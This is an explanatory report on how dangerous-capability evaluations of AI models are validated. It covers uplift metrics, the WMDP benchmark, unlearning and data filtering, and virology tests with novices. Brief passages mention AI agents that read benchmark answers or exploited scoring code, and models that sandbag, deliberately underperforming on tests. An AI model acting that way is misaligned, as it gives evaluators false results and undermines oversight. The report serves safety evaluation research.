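# How to validate dangerous-capability evaluations: useful performance or proof of real-world uplift

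## What a dangerous-capability evaluation claims, and two ways to validate it

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system has an ability that could contribute to serious harm, such as giving useful help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks, or carrying out the research that produces more powerful AI systems. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and academic groups run their own. The results affect whether a company releases a model and which safeguards it adds.

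The tests come in several forms. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that evaluators score the same way for every model. In red-teaming, specialists try to draw harmful output from a model by any means they can think of. In an uplift trial, researchers compare people who have access to an AI system with people who do not. They do this to estimate uplift, which is how much more successful a person or group is at a task with access to the AI system than with only the tools they would otherwise have.

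Dangerous-capability evaluations are stand-ins for the real danger, because nobody can ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon and count how many succeed, and real attacks are too rare to supply the missing data. An evaluation therefore has to be validated in some other way. One way is to show that it is useful, meaning that it gives sensible results and people who act on them get what they wanted. The other is to show that it resembles the danger it stands for. Much of the dispute over these evaluations arises because a test can be useful and still bear little resemblance to that danger.

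### From a score to added risk

Suppose a model answers 60% of a set of virology questions correctly, and a reader concludes that the model makes an attack more likely. That conclusion depends on three inferences: that the score reflects an ability, that the ability would help a real person, and that this help would add risk.

Even the first is less direct than it looks. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, point out that most AI evaluators tacitly use classical test theory, an early-twentieth-century model of human testing. It treats an observed score φ as a true score θ plus a random error ε:

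φ = θ + ε

The errors average zero and have nothing to do with ability. That is a reasonable assumption about people. It fails for current AI systems, whose results shift systematically with the wording of a question, the settings that control how the model generates text, and the instructions that surround the task. Jo and Wilson give each of these its own term, for a single question i:

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

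Here s(xᵢ) is the effect of phrasing, r(h) is the effect of the settings, and g(c) is the effect of the context. Running the same questions again under the same conditions averages out ε but does not change the other terms.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. The psychologist Samuel Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), names two threats to it. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test is too narrow and omits part of the ability. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when something other than the ability changes the score. Both occur in AI testing. A multiple-choice exam can cover what a model knows about laboratory work but omit whether it can work out why an experiment failed. A model can also score low because it refuses alarming-sounding questions, or high because it saw the questions during training, whatever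 its actual ability. AI agents (models that act through software tools over many steps) can earn undeserved scores in other ways. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes agents that read the benchmark's answers directly or exploited the scoring code.

The second inference is from the model's ability in the test to what a person could do with its help. That person has to think of the right question, notice when an answer is wrong, and carry the answer out with real equipment. This inference depends on external validity, the degree to which a result holds outside the conditions of the test. The record for AI benchmarks in general is not encouraging. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, cites a study in which an AI agent wrote working code, but people still had to put significant effort into fixing its documentation, formatting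 and quality before it was usable in a real project.

The third inference requires a threat model, which is an explicit account of who might cause which harm, by what steps and with what resources. An AI model could help curious students enormously and add almost nothing to the risk if such students never attempt an attack. Testing the AI model can't establish how many people would attempt one, what materials they could get or who might stop them.

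*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the wider the gap between what evaluators measured and what they claim, the stronger the evidence they need. Its example is a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Claiming that the system can also solve textbook linear algebra questions requires little further evidence, but claiming that it has reached human-expert-level mathematical reasoning requires much more. By the same rule, a test that can't support a broad claim may still support a narrower one, so discarding it would waste evidence.

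### The performance standard and the representation standard

Under the performance standard, an evaluation is valid if it reproduces known phenomena and supports interventions that work. An evaluator checks whether the test ranks models and people as other evidence predicts, whether it reproduces established results, and whether changes guided by its scores have the intended effect. If developers remove hazardous knowledge from a model and its score drops while unrelated abilities remain, that is evidence that the test is valid. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) comes close to this position, remarking that evaluations have always had flaws and need only provide "a useful proxy for capability progress".

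Under the representation standard, an evaluation is valid only if someone can show that its results represent real-world uplift. The evaluator starts from a threat model and checks whether the tasks are ones the person in that model would face, whether the participants have that person's skills, and whether the comparison group has the search engines, textbooks and older software that the person would otherwise use.

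Both names are this report's own, and the literature has no settled terms for the contrast. In Salaudeen and colleagues' terms, the performance standard relies mostly on criterion validity (agreement with an already validated standard, or success in predicting later outcomes), and the representation standard relies mostly on construct and external validity. The closest parallels to the two standards, though, come from older arguments about scientific models.

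Parker's *Model Evaluation* (2020), a paper in the philosophy of science, contrasts two views of what makes a scientific model good. On the first, a model's quality depends on how accurately and completely it represents its target. On the second, which Parker defends, quality is relative to a purpose. A model is adequate for a purpose, in a given type of use, if people who use it that way are very likely to achieve the purpose. One of the paper's examples is a computer model that researchers used to screen water policies for the Rhine delta in the Netherlands through the end of the century. The model had to be accurate enough about floods and droughts, but also fast enough to test a great many policies in a limited time, so a more faithful but slower model could have served the researchers worse.

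Adequacy for purpose supports the performance standard only in part. On Parker's account, a scientific model has to jointly suit its target, its user, the method of use, the background circumstances and the goal. If the goal is to rank AI models by their knowledge of virology, a set of exam questions may be adequate. If the goal is to predict how much an AI model would help a novice, the test must also suit novices and their circumstances, which makes adequacy for purpose very similar to the representation standard. Much of the disagreement over the two standards is about the purpose of the evaluation.

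Parker also considers what evaluators can do when a direct test is impossible. Modellers don't want to wait for a breach at a nuclear reactor to test a simulation of radioactive dispersal, so they test it on other materials in other places. They then have to allow for the differences. If the trial sites had simple terrain and the reactor stands in complicated terrain, success at the trial sites is only weak evidence that the simulation would work at the reactor. Every dangerous-capability evaluation is an indirect test in this sense.

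Sargent (2013), in *Verification and validation of simulation models*, draws a similar distinction in engineering. Conceptual validation concerns the theories and assumptions behind a simulation, while operational validation concerns whether its output is accurate enough for the intended purpose across the conditions where people intend to use it. Sargent also lists a more extreme approach, "positive economics", whose followers require correct outcomes and ignore assumptions and mechanisms. The performance standard resembles operational validation, and a careless version of it comes close to positive economics. Sargent adds that an extremely high degree of confidence in a model is usually impossible when nobody can observe the real system, which limits both standards.

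Jebeile and Barberousse (2016), in *Empirical agreement in model validation*, give the main reason not to settle for agreement with whatever data exist. Modellers can tune a model until it fits, so a good fit may reflect the tuning and be little evidence for the model's hypotheses. Because modellers compare the whole model with the data, they usually cannot tell which part produced the fit. Jebeile and Barberousse allow exceptions, such as some statistical models in life insurance that count as valid just because they predict well, though nobody expects them to explain mortality.

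AI tests have a version of the same problem. A biology benchmark may rank models in the expected order only because newer models are better at nearly everything, in which case a history quiz would rank them in much the same order. Reproducing a known ranking is therefore weak evidence that the test isolates a dangerous ability. An intervention is a stricter check because developers can try to lower one ability while holding the rest steady. Even a successful intervention, however, doesn't show whether the ability would have helped anyone.

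Looking realistic does not make a test valid either. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviews studies that use language models to simulate people in a society. Many of the studies relied solely on subjective judgements of how believable the simulation was, and even the most rigorous did not adequately establish operational validity in Sargent's sense. This warning applies to the representation standard because a test can resemble a threat model only on the surface. Messick observes that detailed, realistic assessments can contain many contextual clues that make a task easier or harder for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

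Messick argues more generally that validity is a property of how people interpret and act on a test's scores, not of the test itself. On this view, the same questions can be valid for tracking progress from one model to the next but invalid for estimating the risk of an attack, so a claim that an evaluation is "validated" is incomplete unless it names a use.

### Two ways to write uplift

Let p₀ be the probability that a person succeeds at a task with ordinary tools, and p₁ the probability that the same kind of person succeeds with the AI system as well. Uplift is then either a difference or a ratio:

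difference = p₁ − p₀

ratio = p₁ / p₀

The choice matters a great deal, as a little arithmetic shows. Each row below is a "fivefold" uplift.

| Success without AI (p₀) | Success with AI (p₁) | Ratio | Difference | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 5 | 0.4 points | 4 |
| 5% | 25% | 5 | 20 points | 200 |
| 20% | 100% | 5 | 80 points | 800 |

For risk, the difference is the more useful of the two. If N people attempt something in a year and each success does harm H on average, the AI system adds roughly N × (p₁ − p₀) × H of expected harm, provided that it does not also change how many people try. The ratio drops the baseline, and with it the scale of the problem. (Four extra successes in a thousand attempts may still be intolerable, if H is large enough.)

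The ratio also cannot exceed 1/p₀, because p₁ cannot exceed 100%. If a quarter of the comparison group succeeds unaided, no AI system could produce more than a fourfold uplift on that task, so a rule that triggers at fivefold would never trigger.

### What a test of one step can show

Most harmful projects have several steps, and most evaluations cover one or two of them. Suppose a project has five necessary steps and a person has an independent 50% chance of completing each one. Their chance of completing the project is 0.5⁵, or 3.1%.

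Now suppose an AI system raises the person's chance of success on one step to 90% and leaves the other steps unchanged. The project then succeeds 5.6% of the time. A test of the improved step would show a gain of 40 percentage points, while the success rate of the whole project rises by 2.5 points. Both rates are multiplied by 1.8, as always happens when the steps are independent.

Suppose instead that the system raises every step to 60%. The project now succeeds 7.8% of the time, which is about two and a half times the original rate and higher than the rate after the dramatic improvement to a single step. But a test of any one step would show a gain of only 10 percentage points. By the usual approximation, researchers would need over 600 people in each group to have a 95% chance of detecting a gain that small. Modest help across a whole project can therefore be more useful to an attacker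 than a large improvement to one step, and much easier for a test to miss.

How much a test of one step shows about the whole project depends on the step. A project cannot succeed more often than its least likely necessary step, so if novices with the AI system still manage some necessary step only 1% of the time, the whole project succeeds at most 1% of the time, whatever help they get elsewhere. Perfect help with a step that people already managed half the time can only double the overall rate. Help with a bottleneck can matter much more. If people had managed one of the five steps only 2% of the time, raising that to 50% would multiply the overall rate by 25. An evaluator needs a threat model to tell which of these cases applies, because the test itself does not show it.

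Assuming the steps are independent simplifies the calculation, but it probably makes the project look harder than it is. A person who is good at one step tends to be good at the next. If the same half of people succeeded at every step, the overall rate would be 50% instead of 3.1%. People can also try again after a failure.

### Ruling out and ruling in

Evaluators look for rule-out evidence, which indicates that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and rule-in evidence, which indicates that it has one. A single test seldom provides both. If a model fails easy questions about something any attacker would have to know, that is rule-out evidence, but passing them shows only that the model meets a minimal requirement. Rule-in evidence requires a demanding test that is close to the real task, and a model may fail such a test just because it was too hard or badly run.

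Rule-out evidence is also less reliable than rule-in evidence because it depends more on elicitation, the effort evaluators make to draw out a model's full ability through prompts, tools or further training. Success shows that a model has an ability, but failure shows only that these evaluators did not find it with the effort they made. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do a potentially dangerous task, because results depend so heavily on the specific examples and prompts. A model may also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

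As models improve, benchmarks become less useful for ruling out dangerous capabilities. A benchmark is saturated when models score so high that it no longer tells them apart. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), the essential feature is that the leading models' scores bunch together, which can happen well below 100%. The paper cites a 2026 preprint that examined 60 widely used benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29 of them. Even among benchmarks less than two years old, the rate was 42.9%, compared with 54.5% for those older than five. Once a test of dangerous knowledge is saturated, its users can no longer rule the ability out, and if the test covered only one step, a high score does not establish uplift either.

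### The proposal to measure harmful uplift directly

One response is to skip the first two inferences and measure what people can do. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose "harmful capability uplift" as a core metric of AI safety. They note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already define some of their risk thresholds by the assistance a model gives, but the companies' methods for measuring it are too different to compare. They also criticize red-teaming because it usually ends when harmful content appears, and testers rarely find out what a motivated person could have done with a search engine instead.

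The proposed experiment has at least three conditions: people working without AI but with their usual tools, the AI system working alone, and people working with the AI system. The uplift ratio is U = HAI/H, the result of people with AI divided by the result of people without it. The AI-only condition is included because people in the combined condition may simply be passing on what the system wrote. Vaccaro and colleagues test whether people with AI do better than either people or the AI system alone by dividing the combined result by the larger of the two separate results. They call a value above 1 synergy.

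They prefer the ratio because it has no units, which they think lets researchers compare it across tasks scored by accuracy, speed or graded quality. But on a graded scale, the ratio depends on where zero is set. Plans that score 20 and 50 give a ratio of 2.5, and if the graders had added ten points to every score, the ratio would fall to 2. Doubling a written plan's score also doesn't mean doubling its chance of success.

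A baseline of zero makes U infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a flag for a wholly new capability that deserves the highest scrutiny. This is sound if the true baseline is zero, but risky in a small trial. If none of eight unaided participants succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 31% (the upper 95% bound). One of the public evaluations that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed had three groups of eight.

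Vaccaro and colleagues reverse the usual statistical priorities of behavioural science because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. They want trials with a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety (for example, U ≥ 5). They also want researchers to test whether an effect lies within limits set in advance, rather than treat "no significant difference" as evidence of safety. The sample size needed depends almost entirely on the baseline. By the same approximation as before, detecting a rise from 5% to 25% takes roughly 80 people per group, while detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.5%, also fivefold, takes nearly 5,000. Past evaluations fall well short of these standards. Of the nine in the review, four did not disclose a sample size, four published no ratio, and only one released its data. The highest published ratio was 2.5.

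It is also difficult in practice to keep the comparison group from using AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns that search engines now have AI built in and that participants can use a commercial chatbot after hours. Either would improve the supposedly unaided group's results and shrink the measured uplift.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports on an attempt to develop a trial protocol and concludes that statistical power and hypothesis tests do not make sense for uplift studies. It favors a rich description of how AI changes what people do over detecting an effect, arguing that regulators do not currently face a go/no-go decision that needs one unambiguous answer. This argument is persuasive when the goal is to understand mechanisms, and small studies can do that well. It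 is less persuasive for a company with a release date, which does face something like a go/no-go decision.

Even a well-run trial of this kind still has the problem of stand-ins, because participants work on safe tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers rate tasks on a common set of dimensions, such as the expertise, tools and time needed, and check whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones. Their thresholds for success are modest. In the main text, they suggest that a stand-in should explain more than 25% of the variance in new data, but in the appendix they accept a correlation of 0.25, which corresponds to about 6% of the variance.

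Trials are also slow, and new models arrive faster than anyone can run them. The proposal therefore ends by bringing benchmarks back, as predictors of uplift:

U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Each BM is a benchmark score, and each β is that benchmark's weight, estimated from past trials. Evaluators would forecast a new model's uplift from inexpensive benchmark scores and save human trials for spot checks and for forecasts that cross a threshold. A benchmark with a large and stable weight would partly meet both standards, because it would be useful for predicting uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues give the form of the equation but no fitted weights. Only five sets of ratios had been published, from trials with different tasks and scoring, so there was little data to fit it to.

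## Hazardous-knowledge questions and the removal of that knowledge from models

An intervention is a stricter check on a test than a ranking of models, and researchers have run that check repeatedly on tests of hazardous knowledge. The test they usually choose is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a public set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, offered it both as a measure of hazardous knowledge and as a target for researchers who are trying to remove that knowledge from models. (The release post, the Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, describes a first version with 4,157 questions.)

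### How the questions stand in for hazardous knowledge

Li and colleagues saw two problems with the evaluations that existed in early 2024. AI companies kept them private, so outside researchers couldn't use them to develop safeguards. The evaluations also covered only a few specific routes to harm, and a model that failed on those might still help with another. A public benchmark would fix both problems, but publishing dangerous questions and answers would help attackers. So the team wrote questions about less dangerous knowledge that is closely related to the dangerous kind.

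The benchmark's questions are based on threat models. The biology threat model runs from the first idea through design, construction and testing to release, and academics and consultants wrote questions that an attacker might face along the way. They limited questions about release because they judged that information too sensitive. At least two experts from different organizations checked every question, other experts screened the biology and chemistry questions for sensitive content, and lawyers helped review the set under US export-control rules. The benchmark cost over $200,000 to develop.

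Each question covers a precursor, a component or a neighbour of the hazardous knowledge. Removing some of these should reduce the hazard more reliably than removing others. Removing a necessary component should obstruct everything that depends on it, because someone who lacks it can't complete the task. A neighbour only tends to appear in the same papers, so a method could erase it and lower the score while leaving the dangerous fact in place.

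Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its facts into a working sequence of steps. WMDP is therefore mainly useful for ruling out dangerous capabilities. Even when it was new, it could rule out little for the leading models, because GPT-4 answered 82% of the biology questions in the first version correctly. For models that strong, WMDP is mostly useful as a target for knowledge removal.

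### Unlearning after training

Unlearning means changing a finished model so that it loses some knowledge and keeps the rest. The method that Li and colleagues developed, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), works on a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. It needs one collection of text to forget (for biology, research papers) and another to retain (Wikipedia articles). Training then minimizes a sum of two penalties:

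L = L_forget + α × L_retain

L_forget is the average squared distance between the model's activations on hazardous text and a large, fixed vector that points in a random direction. Reducing it replaces the model's normal activations on such text with something that the later layers can't use. L_retain is the average squared distance between the model's activations on ordinary text and those of the original model, so reducing it keeps the model's processing of ordinary text much as it was. The weight α sets the balance between the two terms.

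The team applied RMU to three open models. Guessing earns 25% on WMDP, and MMLU is a general exam covering 57 subjects.

| Model | WMDP biology, before and after | WMDP computer security | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

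The biology scores fell most of the way to chance, while general-knowledge scores fell by at most two points. Earlier unlearning methods did much worse. One lowered Zephyr's biology score to 43.8% but also lowered the model's score on a conversation test from 7.33 to 1.43, whereas RMU left it at 7.10.

This partly answers the worry that a biology benchmark only measures general ability, since the biology score changed and general ability barely did. But the method removed introductory virology along with the hazardous kind. With an earlier version of the method, Zephyr's score on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, slightly below chance, though its score on college biology hardly changed.

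To check whether WMDP is a good proxy for hazardous knowledge, Li and colleagues also tested unlearned models on a private set of questions about especially hazardous biology. Scores fell there too, which is the best evidence that WMDP tracks that knowledge. But outsiders can't inspect the private set, and it measures what a model knows, which may differ from what a person could do with the model's help.

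### Filtering the training data

The alternative is to never teach the model the material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch with the same design but different training text. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards, and learned from 550 billion tokens (word fragments).

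Their filter started with a list of 6,178 technical terms. Over 90% of documents contained fewer than two of those terms and went straight into the training data. In the strict version, the team discarded all the others. In a looser version, they ran the flagged documents from the last stage of training through a second model and restored the ones it classified as harmless. In a test that included ordinary web text, the list alone caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. Even so, the strictest filtering lowered average scores on general benchmarks by less than one percentage point, and filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

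On WMDP's biology questions, the unfiltered model scored 52.8%, the strictly filtered one 39.9% and the loosely filtered one 41.2%. On these scores alone, filtering looks weaker than RMU, which had brought models with higher starting scores down to between 31% and 34%. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering directly with circuit breaking, a newer post-training method that, like RMU, scrambles a model's internal response to hazardous text. Circuit breaking also lowered multiple-choice scores slightly more than filtering did.

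Anyone choosing between the methods by multiple-choice accuracy would have picked unlearning after training, which is less durable than filtering the training data. Modest further training has repeatedly restored the scores that unlearning had lowered. No safeguard that O'Brien and colleagues tried, including filtering, withstood all of their attacks, but the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. That is over ten times as much as the post-training methods withstood, though the team concedes that it is not a large amount in absolute terms.

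Several papers from 2026 build on this result. *DETER* (2026) uses filtering as its main comparison and explores whether developers can use the excluded material during training to make the subject harder for a model to learn later. Developers of biological models also rely on filtering. Evo 2's developers, for example, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) took up the open question of how well that protection lasts. It also reports that Rathi and Radford found that filtering lowered scores in the target subject more in larger models, although their largest had only 1.8 billion parameters.

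Unlearning research continues and still measures success in much the same way as in 2024. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) introduces a method that lowers WMDP scores further than RMU does and leaves MMLU scores slightly higher. One of the two test models is again Zephyr-7B. Given what happened to earlier methods, the lower WMDP scores are weak evidence that this method's effects would last any longer.

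### Whether the knowledge is gone

A lower score can mean that a model has lost the knowledge, or only that it has become worse at this kind of question. The second explanation is a serious possibility for WMDP. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, higher than both of their filtered models. They also gave three larger models the answer options without the questions, and those models scored between 50% and 55%, about the same as the unfiltered model did with the questions.

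The team therefore set aside every question that all three models could guess. That left 868, about two-thirds of the biology set.

| Model | All questions | Guessable questions | Remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strict filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Looser filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

Roughly half of the total fall came from the one-third of questions that other models could guess. Some of that fall may still reflect lost knowledge, because spotting the plausible option takes some familiarity with biology, which filtering also removes. On the remaining questions, the filtered models scored about 34%. Random guessing earns 25%, so they kept about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over chance.

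A cloze test hides the answer options. The evaluator presents the question alone and calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, so the model can't compare them. On the 1,076 questions that suited this format, the filtered models performed at chance. They had therefore lost all of their advantage over chance on this test, compared with half when the options were shown.

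O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions, and one of their failed experiments supports this. They rewrote the hazardous papers with false information and trained filtered models on them, expecting scores to fall further, but the scores often rose. Papers full of errors shouldn't teach true facts, so the most likely explanation is that the models became familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

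In a cloze test, the evaluator still supplies the candidate answers. A stronger check would have the model write its own answer and experts grade it, which would identify a model that can explain something it failed to pick from a list. The models in O'Brien and colleagues' study were poorly suited to such a test because they had not been trained to follow instructions or converse. Li and colleagues asked an unlearned model for written answers to two questions, and it produced gibberish. A model that had never been trained on the subject would more likely have written something fluent and wrong, so the gibberish suggests that unlearning disrupted the model's output rather than removed the knowledge, although two questions can't establish much. Li and colleagues themselves say that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

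Some evidence suggests that unlearning does remove knowledge. When Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the right answer from the activations of unlearned models, the classifiers did only slightly better than chance. But such classifiers find only information that the model stores in a simple form. How fast a model relearns the subject is a more demanding check. If it recovers much faster than a model that never studied the material, it probably still had some of the knowledge. Filtered models can serve as the comparison, because they start with little knowledge of the subject. By this measure, unlearning after training mostly hides knowledge, while filtering comes much closer to removing it.

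All of these results depend on one collection of papers, though. Li and colleagues wrote the biology questions from papers that they also included in the text for models to forget. O'Brien and colleagues drew their list of terms from the same collection and used the collection again in their durability tests. Some agreement between the filter and the questions is therefore built in, a problem that Jebeile and Barberousse describe in tuned scientific models. Testing the filtered models on questions that other experts wrote from other sources would show whether the models are ignorant of the subject or mainly of this collection.

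### Whether the removal lowers the risk

Removing hazardous knowledge from a model, even completely, lowers the risk only if attackers needed the model to get it. Suppose a project depends on one piece of knowledge, and people with the model obtain it 95% of the time. If they could find it with a search engine 90% of the time, deleting it from the model would lower the project's chance of success by about a twentieth. If they could find it elsewhere only 10% of the time, deleting it would lower that chance by almost nine-tenths. The benchmark score could fall by the same amount in both cases. Surrogate measures in medicine have the same problem, since a drug can improve a blood test without helping patients live longer.

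Part of WMDP appears to be closer to the first case. Li and colleagues say that their questions about constructing a biological agent mostly cover knowledge that a low-skilled person can readily find online. Limiting a public benchmark to such questions is sensible, but it makes a lower score weaker evidence of lower risk, because questions that are safer to publish are less likely to concern an obstacle that would stop an attacker.

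O'Brien and colleagues used another AI model to write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of relevant papers, then tested their own models with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, so filtering had removed facts but not the ability to read about them. The team replies that if a model can search for the information, a person could run the same search, so the model adds little. That is reasonable up to a point, but the same argument applies to facts inside the model. If they are easy to look up, removing them achieves little too. The reply also assumes that a novice gets as much from a technical paper as a model does, which seems doubtful.

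A broader objection is that attackers are limited mainly by materials and equipment, not knowledge. Li and colleagues respond that laboratory automation and outsourcing may ease those limits, that some knowledge helps people get around them, and that knowledge of more dangerous agents raises the expected harm even when success remains unlikely. These are good reasons to care about hazardous knowledge in general, but they don't establish that WMDP's questions cover the points where attackers get stuck.

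Filtering may also fail to remove the abilities that matter most. It has not reliably prevented toxic language, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works on precise facts because those come from a small share of documents. Working out why an experiment failed, the kind of skill that the Virology Capabilities Test is meant to measure, may draw on most of what a model has learned about science. If this is where novices get stuck, filtering probably could not remove the model's help without making it much less useful to legitimate scientists.

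In the University of Oxford's announcement of *Deep Ignorance*, co-author Stephen Casper said that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities". The experiments cannot support a claim that strong. *Deep Ignorance* states that WMDP's biology questions do not directly evaluate such capabilities, and the team stopped training once the models reached about 50% on those questions.

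An uplift trial could test the claim by comparing people who have only ordinary tools, people who also have a filtered model, and people who have the unfiltered version instead. If their success rates are p₀, p_f and p_u, the share of the uplift that filtering prevents is:

(p_u − p_f) / (p_u − p₀)

This fraction would be the share of the model's help that the removed material accounted for, so a value near 1 would mean nearly all of it. Neither team ran such a trial. The models in *Deep Ignorance* are probably too weak for one, because p_u would barely exceed p₀ and the fraction would be mostly noise.

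### The case for a benchmark that responds to an intervention

Researchers who build safeguards can reasonably argue that they don't need a general measure of danger, only a test that takes few resources to run after every change and a second test to show what else the change did. Using WMDP and MMLU together, researchers found that early unlearning methods severely impaired the models, that RMU removed ordinary virology knowledge, and that filtering left most other abilities intact. They didn't need to know where attackers get stuck to find this out. Because the questions were public, O'Brien and colleagues could also find the shortcuts in them, which outsiders couldn't have done with a company's private test.

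Li and colleagues suggest another modest use, in which a high score triggers a fuller evaluation by human experts. For that purpose, the benchmark only has to avoid missing dangerous models, and some false alarms are acceptable.

When filtering adds less than 1% to a developer's computing and lowers general-ability scores by less than a point, a fair chance that it prevents some harm is enough reason to do it. Publishing a model's weights is a much bigger decision because nobody can recall them afterwards, and a low WMDP score is poor grounds for it. The evidence for adding filtering to other safeguards is much stronger than the evidence for dropping one of those safeguards because the score fell.

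WMDP may become less useful as researchers compete on it with more methods. Ulurmak and Kurban cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, but they caution that symptoms alone don't show which mechanism caused them. The gap between WMDP's multiple-choice and cloze results is a symptom with several possible causes. Researchers can narrow these down by developing a method on the multiple-choice questions and then testing it on written answers not used in its development. If scores fall by a similar amount on both, the method has probably removed knowledge.

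## The virology test: models alone, experts, and novices with a model

WMDP mostly tests facts, and test-takers can often guess its answers from the options alone. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from 2025, is harder to pass that way because test-takers have to work out what has gone wrong with a laboratory procedure. Researchers have given VCT to AI models on their own, to virologists, and to novices with and without a model's help, so the results offer partial evidence of whether a model's score translates into uplift.

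### Models and virologists

Researchers from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic prevention, and the Center for AI Safety led the work on the test and consulted virologists to create the questions. In a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) explain that the developers wanted practical questions whose answers nobody could find online, and put them through an extensive review. Many questions include images, and many depend on tacit knowledge, which scientists pick up by working and seldom write down.

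Each question lists several statements, and the test-taker must select every correct one and none of the others. With six statements, a random guess succeeds about once in 64 attempts. Evaluators can also run VCT as an ordinary multiple-choice test or have graders mark written answers, but both formats are easier for models.

For the human comparison, virologists answered questions in their own declared specialties, with 15 to 30 minutes for each and access to anything except language models and colleagues. They averaged 22.1%. According to TIME, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.6%. o3 outscored 94% of the virologists, even within their specialties. Matching questions to specialties matters because a broadly trained model would beat most specialists on questions outside their field. o3's result was still the highest when Ho and Berg wrote in June 2025. Developers have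 since released several generations of stronger models, so o3's result is best treated as a minimum for what current models could score.

In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) ran 27 models, released between November 2022 and April 2025, ten times each on eight biology benchmarks. On the VCT questions without images, the top score rose more than fourfold over that period, and o3 reached about twice the virologists' score.

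In its newsletter *AISN 52 An Expert Virology Benchmark*, the Center for AI Safety took the results to suggest that AI has surpassed human experts in practical virology knowledge. That conclusion depends on why the experts, working in their own specialties with internet access, missed nearly four in five questions. Part of the reason is the format, since one misjudged statement loses the whole question. Another part may be that the questions are so specialised that, as Ho and Berg note, they approach the limits of what experts agree on. A model could then gain marks by matching the opinions of the people who wrote and reviewed the questions, even where those opinions are wrong. But this probably explains only some of the gap. Ho and Berg think it implausible, given the review process, that as many as half of the questions have faulty answers.

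### Novices with a model

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave VCT and seven other sets of biology-related tasks to people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. ("In silico" means done entirely on a computer.) The team came mainly from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers.

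The study had two groups of participants. The first was ten people from mostly non-scientific backgrounds, with degrees in subjects such as English, film and communications. They answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI models and tasks with only the internet, so each person served as their own comparison. The second group was 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience. They did the longer coding tasks, usually one each, with or without models.

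Participants in the assisted condition could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, once Anthropic released it, Claude Opus 4. They could also use Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and writes a report. Participants in the control condition used ordinary web search with AI summaries turned off. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for a VCT question to 13 hours for a long virology design task.

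Zhang and colleagues describe the assisted novices as 4.16 times more accurate than the controls, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). Adjusted accuracy was about 5% for the controls and a little over 17% for the assisted novices, which is roughly three and a half times as high, or a gain of 12 percentage points. The assisted novices still got more than four-fifths of the answers wrong.

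The gain on VCT itself was larger. Novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models, compared with 22.2% for the virologists. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a similar set of questions about handling pathogens, novices went from 10.4% to 41.3%, and experts scored 31.0%. Four of the eight benchmarks had expert scores, and novices with models beat the experts on three of them. The exception was a test of basic molecular biology techniques, where these novices scored 25.3% and the experts 32.5%.

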